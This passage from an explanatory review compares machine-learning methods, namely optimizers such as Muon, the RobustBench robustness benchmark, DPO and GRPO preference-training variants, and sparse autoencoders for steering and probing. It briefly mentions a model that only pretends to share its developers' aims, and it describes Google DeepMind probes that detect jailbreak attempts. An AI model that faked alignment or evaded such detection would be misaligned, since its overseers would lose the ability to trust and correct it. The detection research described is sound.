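In a sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a gain of about 10 per cent for Muon at 1.2 billion weights. They raised the gain to between 20 and 30 per cent by holding the overall size of each block of weights constant during training. This time they were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

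The answer also depends on whether researchers compare optimizers on equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer on very small models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test error in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, AdamW did 3 to 7 per cent better on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half the time. They used a basic version of Muon on a single processor, and better software for large models reduces this extra computing time considerably.

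Some of the new optimizers are also close relatives. For a block of weights, the gradient is a matrix, G. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, multiplies G on both sides by corrections calculated from past gradients. Khona and colleagues show that if Shampoo uses only the current gradient, its update becomes

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) × G × (GᵀG)^(−1/4)

which is what Muon computes, approximately, when its momentum is switched off. Suppose G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The corrections on each side are then ½ and 1, so the 4 becomes ½ × 4 × ½ = 1, and the 1 stays as it is. Both methods stop one strong direction from dominating the step. Muon is still a useful contribution, because it doesn't have to store Shampoo's corrections.

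The contribution of each of Muon's many descendants is harder to see. The NVIDIA team lists ten, including Muon+, Muon++, AdaMuon and NorMuon, and *MuonQ* (2026) points out that several variants mainly add a normalization step at different places. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), a model with 760 million weights finished with an error of 2.847 when trained with AdamW, and between 2.791 and 2.806 when trained with Muon, AdaMuon, SOAP or the paper's own method. Most of the improvement over AdamW therefore came with the idea that these methods share.

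Weak baselines also persist. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune for a strong AdamW baseline. A few months earlier, *OLion* (2026) had introduced another optimizer and compared it with AdamW and Muon at their default settings, "to ensure a fair comparison".

### Defences for image classifiers

Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier misidentify it. This is a safety problem because someone could make such changes on purpose, and researchers have proposed many defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) refers to more than 3,000 papers on the subject, but says it was often unclear which defences worked. Several that had looked strong failed when other researchers tested them harder.

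A weak test, like a weak baseline, makes a new method look better than it is. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change for a large network, so testers search for changes that cause errors. If they find one for 30 images out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 70 per cent. A better search might find one for 55 images and lower the limit to 45 per cent. An inventor who searches less thoroughly will therefore report a higher score.

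RobustBench's organizers, rather than a defence's inventors, run the final tests. They use the same strong set of tests on every model and publish the results, which covered more than 120 models in an early version. They exclude some types of defence that tend to defeat the standard tests without making the classifier much more robust. They also flag doubtful results and invite outsiders to design tests for individual defences, since inventors could otherwise adapt their work to a fixed test. If an outsider's test gives a lower score, they publish it. In 2021, the best model on a common set of small images classified 92 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy was at most 67 per cent.

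RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). That study also found that recent robust models come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy on unaltered images, though the gap is still substantial. The shared test doesn't show which training method caused the improvement, because the models on the leaderboard also differ greatly in design, training budget and data, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes.

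### Five questions for judging a research area

These cases and the history of metaheuristics suggest five questions to ask about any area where new methods appear quickly:

| Question | Sign of redundant invention | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do named methods multiply? | New names appear faster than anyone can compare them | Researchers test the variants and drop most of them |
| Do they reduce to a common form? | Changing a setting or a small part turns one method into another, and the papers don't mention it | A method has a useful part with no earlier equivalent |
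| Do gains survive tuned baselines? | The lead disappears when every method gets similar tuning | Independent testers still find a gain large enough to matter |
| Does the test reward an artefact? | An irrelevant change to the test reverses the ranking | The ranking holds on new data and under harder tests |
| Do users adopt the methods? | Mostly the inventors of similar methods use them | People who bear the cost of a bad choice switch to them |

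The number of names is, by itself, weak evidence of a problem. In a young field nobody knows yet which variant will work, so trying many is sensible. A common form can even be a sign of progress, because researchers can then see which parts they can vary. Adoption is also an unreliable measure of a method's quality. Harmony search stayed popular after Weyland's analysis, and a good method may spread slowly because changing established software takes a lot of work.

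The experiments on baselines and artefacts should therefore count most. We can call an area's inventions redundant only if it has many closely related methods whose advantages disappear in fair tests. If the advantages survive, the area may have too many names, but its researchers are still making progress.

By this standard, most of the neural recommenders in the 2019 study look redundant, at least as ways of making better recommendations. Named optimizers also multiplied, and low learning rates for AdamW inflated many of their claimed gains, but Muon and SOAP kept a smaller advantage. The diagnosis fits many of the optimizers derived from Muon better than it fits Muon itself. In November 2026, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* still described AdamW as the standard optimizer, although the developers of the large language model Kimi K2 had already used a version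 of Muon to train it.

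## Preference-training methods for language models, 2023 to 2026

Preference training adjusts a language model using human or automated judgements of which answer is better. Developers use it to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers, so it is one of the most practical parts of alignment research. It also includes many similar methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists 19 variants of one method, direct preference optimization (DPO), and dates them all to 2024.

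### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO grew out of an older procedure with three stages, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. From these choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

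σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the scores differ by 1, people choose the better answer about 73 per cent of the time.

In the third stage, the developer changes the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, so the developer also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. For each prompt, the aim is to maximize

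(average of r(y)) − β × KL(p, q)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to the prompt, and q(y) is the same probability for the starting model, or reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the answers that the model in training gives. It is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move further apart. The setting β determines how heavily training penalizes this difference.

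### From the penalized reward to DPO

This last stage is complex and often unstable, partly because the model has to keep generating new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the known solution to the maximization problem:

p*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

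Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the Gibbs distribution from simulated annealing, with β as the temperature, rewards instead of costs, and the starting model's probabilities as weights. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the starting model gives each with probability 0.5. With β = 1, the best model gives the better answer with probability 0.73. With β = 0.1, the penalty hardly matters, and the probability is above 0.9999.

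For a real model, Z is a sum over every possible answer and is too expensive to calculate. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

People's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same Z because they belong to the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z. In the example with β = 1, log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5) is about 1, the difference between the rewards.

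The developer can therefore train the language model directly on people's choices. Let p₁ and q₁ be the two models' probabilities for the answer that people preferred, and p₂ and q₂ their probabilities for the one they rejected. The margin m is

m = log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)

and DPO's loss for this pair is

−log σ(βm)

The two models start out the same, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each pair's effect on the update is proportional to σ(−βm), so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found DPO at least as effective as the older procedure for summarization, dialogue and controlling sentiment.

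### What five variants change

The variants in this table use the same quantities. For ORPO and SimPO, s = p^(1/n) is the typical probability of one token (a word or part of a word) in an answer of n tokens, and o = log(s/(1 − s)) is its log-odds.

| Method | Loss | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2023 | −log σ(βm) | |
| SLiC, 2023 | max(0, 1 − βm) | Stops pushing once the margin is large enough |
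| IPO, 2024 | (m − 1/(2β))² | Aims for a fixed margin |
| KTO, 2024 | Good answer: λ₁σ(β(z − log(p/q))); bad answer: λ₂σ(β(log(p/q) − z)) | Learns from single answers, not pairs |
| ORPO, 2024 | −log s₁ − λ log σ(o₁ − o₂) | Needs no reference model; learns from good examples at the same time |
| SimPO, 2024 | −log σ(β log s₁ − β log s₂ − γ) | Needs no reference model; allows for length; requires a margin γ |

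In KTO, z estimates how far the model has drifted on average, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the good and bad answers. In ORPO, λ sets the weight of the comparison relative to learning from examples.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) is the closest of these methods to a metaphor-named algorithm. It is named after two psychologists, and *KTO* (2024) borrows from their prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses against a reference point, z in the formula. But the paper states the method in standard mathematics, and the method is useful in practice because it can train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which many companies have when they don't have paired answers.

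### Three losses, one margin

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC each apply a function f to the same scaled margin, βm. They write IPO's loss as (βm − 1)². Multiplying the formula in the table by 4β² gives (2βm − 1)², the same loss with β doubled.

| Scaled margin | DPO (logistic) | IPO (squared) | SLiC (hinge) |
|---|---|---|---|
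| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 4 | 0 |

When the margin is 0.1, increasing it reduces the DPO, SLiC and IPO losses. When the margin is 3, DPO still pushes it up a little, SLiC has no effect, and IPO pushes it back towards 1.

Statisticians had used all three loss functions for decades to train programs that sort things into two classes. Tang and colleagues took three more from the same literature (the exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage losses) and noted that nobody had yet made preference-training methods from them. They could have published each as a separate method with its own acronym, but they presented them as members of one family.

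The match between DPO and IPO is closer than that between the grey wolf optimizer and particle swarms, because changing f turns one loss exactly into the other. The team that found it included six of the seven researchers who had introduced IPO, so it didn't take hostile critics. The match with SLiC is looser. According to *RePO* (2025), the original SLiC method compares the answers' log-probabilities and adds a term that keeps the model from changing too much.

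Tang and colleagues also worked out what the choice of f does early in training. For a small margin, a smooth f is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)βm + ½f″(0)β²m²

The middle term pushes the margin up, and the last term pulls it back towards 0, its value at the start of training. The last term's relative strength is β for the squared loss and β/2 for the logistic loss, so DPO needs a β about twice as large as IPO's to limit the margin equally. If a researcher uses the same β for both, the methods differ in penalty strength as well as in loss.

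They tested six losses on a summarization task with a wide range of β. The two squared losses did best with β at about 1 and most of the others at about 10, but their best results were similar. This experiment is better evidence of redundancy than the shared formula, because researchers can always define a broader family. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one that includes theirs.

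### Eight methods with equal tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison so far. It covers eight methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model, and examines two differences between them.

The methods differ in how they score each answer and in how the loss uses the scores. Most use DPO's score, log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the trained model and the reference model, but ORPO and ASFT use the odds. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so their losses depend only on the gap between the two scores. ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are pointwise, so their losses separately push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers score 1 and −1 in one pair, and 5 and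 3 in another. With β = 1, DPO's loss is 0.13 for both pairs, because the gap is 2 each time. ASFT's loss is 0.63 for the first pair and 3.06 for the second, because the second pair's rejected answer has a high score.

ORPO and ASFT originally combined preference training with learning from good examples, and neither had a β parameter. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two stages and added β. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, separating the stages raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8 to 24.1 per cent, close to DPO's 23.4, and ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4. In a second set-up with more training data, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Much of ORPO's apparent disadvantage therefore came from the training procedure rather than its loss.

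The team tried at least six values of β for every method, usually with three or four learning rates. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best β ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1 for SimPO, with DPO at 0.003. All the experiments together would have taken a single GPU 651 days.

These are some of the results after tuning, in per cent. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests, and a language model again judges the responses. The last column is the average success rate on six mathematics tests.

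| Method | Type | Summaries, 3 billion weights | ArenaHard, 8 billion | Mathematics, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 |
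| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 |

On the summaries, all the methods except ASFT did about equally well. On ArenaHard, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. If being pairwise or pointwise made no difference, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places only once in 70 times. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same split with Mistral 7B, and on mathematics with a 14-billion-parameter model. Whether the score was log(p/q) or odds made no consistent difference.

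One difference between the methods did matter, but their names don't describe it. Within the pairwise group, SimPO and ORPO scored slightly above DPO on ArenaHard, but the margins of error overlap.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity because they keep moving the scores of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it has too little with either type of method, so the gap between the two types should appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their results fit this explanation and a small artificial experiment supports it, but it is still a hypothesis. They also found that 5 to 10 per cent of the example conversations from the first stage were enough to reach at least 95 per cent of the full score, which may interest a developer more than the choice between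 DPO and IPO.

### Later comparisons

Li trained DPO and the 19 variants five times each on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on school mathematics problems. DPO solved 49.8 per cent of them. After a correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2 per cent.

Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. ORPO was 4.1 points ahead of DPO and still missed the corrected threshold, so a real gain of one or two points would have had little chance of passing. A software bug also gave many runs the same data order regardless of the random seed, so the five repetitions were not fully independent.

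Li also used default settings for every variant, including β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. At these values, SimPO reaches its required margin only when a typical token of the preferred answer is about 150 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. *SimPO* (2024) mentions that a β of 10 sometimes works better, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best mathematics results for SimPO with a β of 20, using larger models from the same series. The low β may therefore explain most of Li's poor result for SimPO. Even with these settings, SimPO came first on a model with 7 billion weights, at 85.8 per cent against 83.9 for DPO.

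*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a smaller comparison with results similar to those of the two large ones. In preliminary tests on two review-writing tasks, IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant, CPO, did not consistently beat DPO.

### GRPO and its successors

DPO and its variants usually learn from a fixed collection of answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes back to reinforcement learning, with the model writing new answers throughout training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for this, needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO replaces the critic with a group of answers to the same prompt. If answer i gets a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

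Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and get a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. To keep each update small, GRPO stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability reaches, for example, 1.2 times its old value.

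A second wave of names followed in 2025:

| Method | Change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the answer |
| DAPO | Raises the upper limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28; skips groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong; gives every token the same weight; treats overlong answers separately |
| GSPO | Compares old and new probabilities for the whole answer, not for each token |
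| CISPO | Caps the ratio of new to old probability when using it as a weight, so tokens beyond the limit still count |

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a nearly solved problem can have an outsized effect on training. If seven of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is only 0.33, and dividing by it changes the advantage of the one wrong answer from −0.88 to −2.65. Dr. GRPO avoids this by omitting the division. GRPO also gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a 100-token answer counts nine times as much as one in a 900-token answer. DAPO corrects this by weighting all tokens equally.

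### Which changes help depends on the model

The inventors give conflicting advice, for instance on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. It used both base models, which have had only initial training on text, and aligned models, which developers have already trained to follow instructions. The training problems had three levels of difficulty.

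Most of the changes helped in some conditions and not in others:

- Leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all answers get the same reward, and made little difference on hard ones.
- A higher upper limit helped aligned models but did nothing for base models or made them worse. The best limit was 1.32 for the smaller aligned model and 1.28 for the larger one.
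- Equal weights for all tokens helped base models, but aligned models usually did better with equal weights for all answers.
- Ignoring overlong answers helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens and made much less difference with 20,000.

Papers that contradict each other can both be right about their own experiments. Liu and colleagues combined two techniques with PPO's loss and no critic, and called the result Lite PPO. One technique gives all tokens equal weight, and the other subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch. On base models, Lite PPO did better than both GRPO and DAPO, which has more components. This is a good argument for ablation, but they tested only one series of models, and their published configuration lists a single random seed.

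Li's experiment included two of the newer methods, GSPO and CISPO. On the model with 1.5 billion weights, a version of GRPO solved 58 per cent of the problems, GSPO 40 per cent and CISPO 5 per cent. The CISPO runs broke down numerically, so this result reflects one implementation and its settings and is not evidence against the method itself.

### How much a score changes by chance

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined how reliable the test scores were. A popular test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for generating the answers, and the standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers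 are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8.

They then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for the smallest tests. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion weights | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| The same after Open-RS1 training | 28.9 | 21.3 |
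| The same after Open-RS3 training | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| The same after FastCuRL training | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| The same after DeepScaleR training | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's answers. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent from further reinforcement learning, but these gains disappeared in the retest. Of the reinforcement-learning projects that started from this model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

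Reinforcement learning helped much more when it started from a base model. On a test of 500 problems, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights rose from 64.3 to 79.4 per cent after training with Dr. GRPO. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model scored 82.9. The rise shows that reinforcement learning worked, but there was no comparison with plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much Dr. GRPO's changes contributed.

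These results for GRPO and its successors, Li's experiments, and the mathematics part of Gorbatovski and colleagues' work all concern reasoning ability. Researchers like mathematics because a program can check the answers, but a model that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily more honest or less willing to help a criminal. The tests with summaries and user requests are closer to alignment because they measure whether a judge prefers the answers, though the judge was usually another language model. None of these comparisons tested whether one method makes a model safer than another.

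### Failures that the variants repaired

The inventors of these variants had better reasons than the inventors of most animal algorithms. IPO addresses a weakness in DPO, which Tang and colleagues illustrate with an example of three possible answers. If people always prefer the same answer, DPO keeps raising its probability towards 1, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model stops working. The squared and hinge losses prevent this. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are hardly ever so consistent, and that DPO behaves reasonably well in practice.

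DPO's scores can rank a pair of answers correctly even when the model is more likely to give the rejected one, a mismatch that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes. Suppose the starting model gives a preferred answer with probability 0.01 and a rejected answer of the same length with probability 0.1. If training changes these to 0.02 and 0.05, DPO's margin rises to 1.39 and its scores rank the pair correctly, but the model is still more likely to give the rejected answer. SimPO avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities themselves.

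Preference-training variants are much easier to compare than metaphor-named algorithms. Their papers mostly use the same symbols, so a reader can see within minutes that IPO replaces one function with another. Many researchers also publish their code. Li's framework includes 51 training algorithms, and a newcomer can add another by writing only its loss. Optimization researchers took years to build comparable tools for metaheuristics.

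### Signs of redundancy

The question about names is the easiest to answer of the five for judging a research area. Liu and colleagues refer to hundreds of papers on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 alone. New variants of DPO kept appearing in 2026, including HyPO, from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026); a method meant to need less tuning, from *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026); and *ξ-DPO* (2026).

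Many of the methods reduce to a common form, but their inventors usually acknowledge this, and the reduction has helped researchers identify which parts matter. However, when pairwise losses for the same data are tuned similarly, their advantages over DPO mostly shrink to within the margin of error.

Newer papers still differ in how they treat the baseline. HyPO's inventors ran DPO and HyPO with identical settings, taken from an earlier DPO model. This isolates the effect of their change, as Hooker recommended, but doesn't show that HyPO beats a well-tuned DPO. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's performance depends strongly on β and the learning rate, and that developers need to tune both for each model, dataset and goal. *ξ-DPO* reports better results than SimPO even after SimPO was tuned over several rounds. This comparison is fairer, though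 ξ-DPO's inventors ran it themselves.

Li's results also show a test rewarding an artefact, because SimPO had mainly taught the model to write its answers the way the test expected. When answers had to be in exactly the right format, SimPO beat ordinary training on example answers by 85.8 per cent to 76.4 on the model with 7 billion weights. When Li accepted correct answers in any format, SimPO's score fell by 4.9 points and the score for ordinary training rose by 3.9, leaving a difference of less than 1 point.

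Most pairwise variants of DPO therefore seem redundant if the goal is to get better scores from the same pairs. KTO is not redundant, because it can use data that DPO can't, and neither is GRPO, because it does without PPO's critic. It is too early to tell whether GRPO's successors are redundant, because the value of each change depends so much on the model and the training problems.

Adoption supports a similar division. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted approach to preference training, and reports that a smaller, carefully selected mixture of preference data produced better models than larger datasets. The second-wave methods GRPO, GSPO and CISPO come from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, which have more at stake because they train large models themselves. However, a company that uses its own method hasn't necessarily compared it with all the others.

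## Sparse autoencoders and steering methods, 2023 to 2026

Preference training changes how a model behaves by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can read. If researchers could read them, they might catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, which its answers alone may not reveal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for something people understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was among the first papers to try this on language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer versions, all from 2024.

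### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers (2,304 in Google's small Gemma-2-2B model). A single number is hard to interpret because several unrelated things can change it. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model uses more concepts than it has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

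A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the model's activity x into a longer list of feature values h, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activity:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature costly.

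Suppose the activity is x = (3, 4.5) and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first two features to 3 and 4.5 rebuilds x perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4.5) = 0.75. Setting only the third feature, to 5.4, rebuilds x as (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09 and the penalty is 0.54, for a total of 0.63, so training favours the single feature. If the texts that activate this feature are all about baseball, researchers label it "baseball". Since an autoencoder can have 65,000 features or more, another language model usually writes the labels.

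### What the named versions repair

The penalty has a side effect. Lowering the third feature from 5.4 to 5.35 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so training makes active features too weak. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), set out to remove the penalty's side effects. Later versions dealt with other defects:

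| Version | Defect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | The penalty weakens active features | One calculation decides which features are active, and another decides how strongly |
| TopK | The penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly | Keeps the k highest values and sets the rest to 0 |
| JumpReLU | Weak, accidental values count as active | Gives each feature a threshold and leaves values above it unchanged |
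| BatchTopK | TopK spends as many features on a simple token as on a complicated one | Picks the highest values across a whole batch of tokens |
| Matryoshka | General features develop gaps | Trains nested sets of features, and even the smallest set has to rebuild the activity by itself |

Feature absorption causes the gaps in the last row. A text about pigs should activate both the "mammal" and "pig" features, but training favors activating fewer features. As a result, "pig" can come to cover both meanings, leaving "mammal" inactive whenever the animal is a pig. Anyone who then uses the "mammal" feature to find texts about mammals will unknowingly miss the ones about pigs. The smallest set in a Matryoshka autoencoder has too few features to include one for pigs, so it has to learn the general concept. This version is named after Russian nesting dolls, a metaphor that describes the design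 accurately.

### Steering, and a comparison with simpler methods

Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model writes. Steering replaces the activity x with

x + αw

where w is the direction for a concept and α is the strength. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the activity (3, 4.5) becomes (6, 8.5). The rest of the model continues from there, and its answer should now bring in baseball. If α is too small, nothing happens. If it is too large, the model stops following the user's instruction.

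The direction can come from an autoencoder's decoder or from simpler sources, such as the difference in means. This is the average activity on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 gave 1.5, and any rating of 0 gave 0. The team chose the steering strength for each concept using half the instructions and tested it on the other half. For detection, they measured how often a method scored a text with the concept higher than one without it, where guessing would give 0.5.

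| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of further training | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | | 0.914 |

Asking the model to mention a concept worked more than five times as well as steering it with an autoencoder. The autoencoders were at a disadvantage in one respect, because most of the other methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept and the autoencoders had none. Using those examples to choose a better feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the original feature labels must have been poor. But counting words detected concepts just as well, and the better-chosen features didn't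 improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels help with steering. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B's autoencoders with the tags people had put on their Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. But they didn't rerun LoRA with the new labels. Prompting improved with these simpler labels and stayed ahead, so LoRA might have improved too. They also tested only concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature, and a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour can't count on finding one. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products.

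### Probing on 113 datasets

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expected sparse autoencoders to improve probes. If a few readable features capture the concept, a probe that uses only those features should need less data and learn fewer accidental patterns.

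"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" uses 113 datasets to simulate a researcher choosing between methods. For each dataset, the researcher tries five kinds of ordinary probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. The researcher then repeats this with autoencoder probes among the options. If autoencoders add anything, the second result should be better on average. This design avoids the mistake in metric learning of choosing settings based on test results.

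With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe was selected on 14 datasets, but the average test result fell slightly. The average didn't rise when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. Validation results would have been misleading with false labels or unfamiliar test data, so in those cases the team compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99 on the same scale as AxBench's detection score) but scored only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French.

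An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoders when the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which autoencoders outperformed the competing probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but those probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the team added ordinary probes that could also use the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

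They also compared eight versions, from the 2023 original to Matryoshka. The newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind changes course

*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, April 2024) lists two main goals for Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers: scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying the basic science behind them. The following year, the team announced that it was giving this work a lower priority, and *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) explains why.

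The team had tested whether probes could recognize users with harmful intentions. The training data included several jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and the final test used different ones. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activity, scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A probe on any single feature of the original autoencoders couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, although the team had expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar data. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

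Part of the cause was information lost by the autoencoder. A linear probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the rest came from flaws in their autoencoders. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it.

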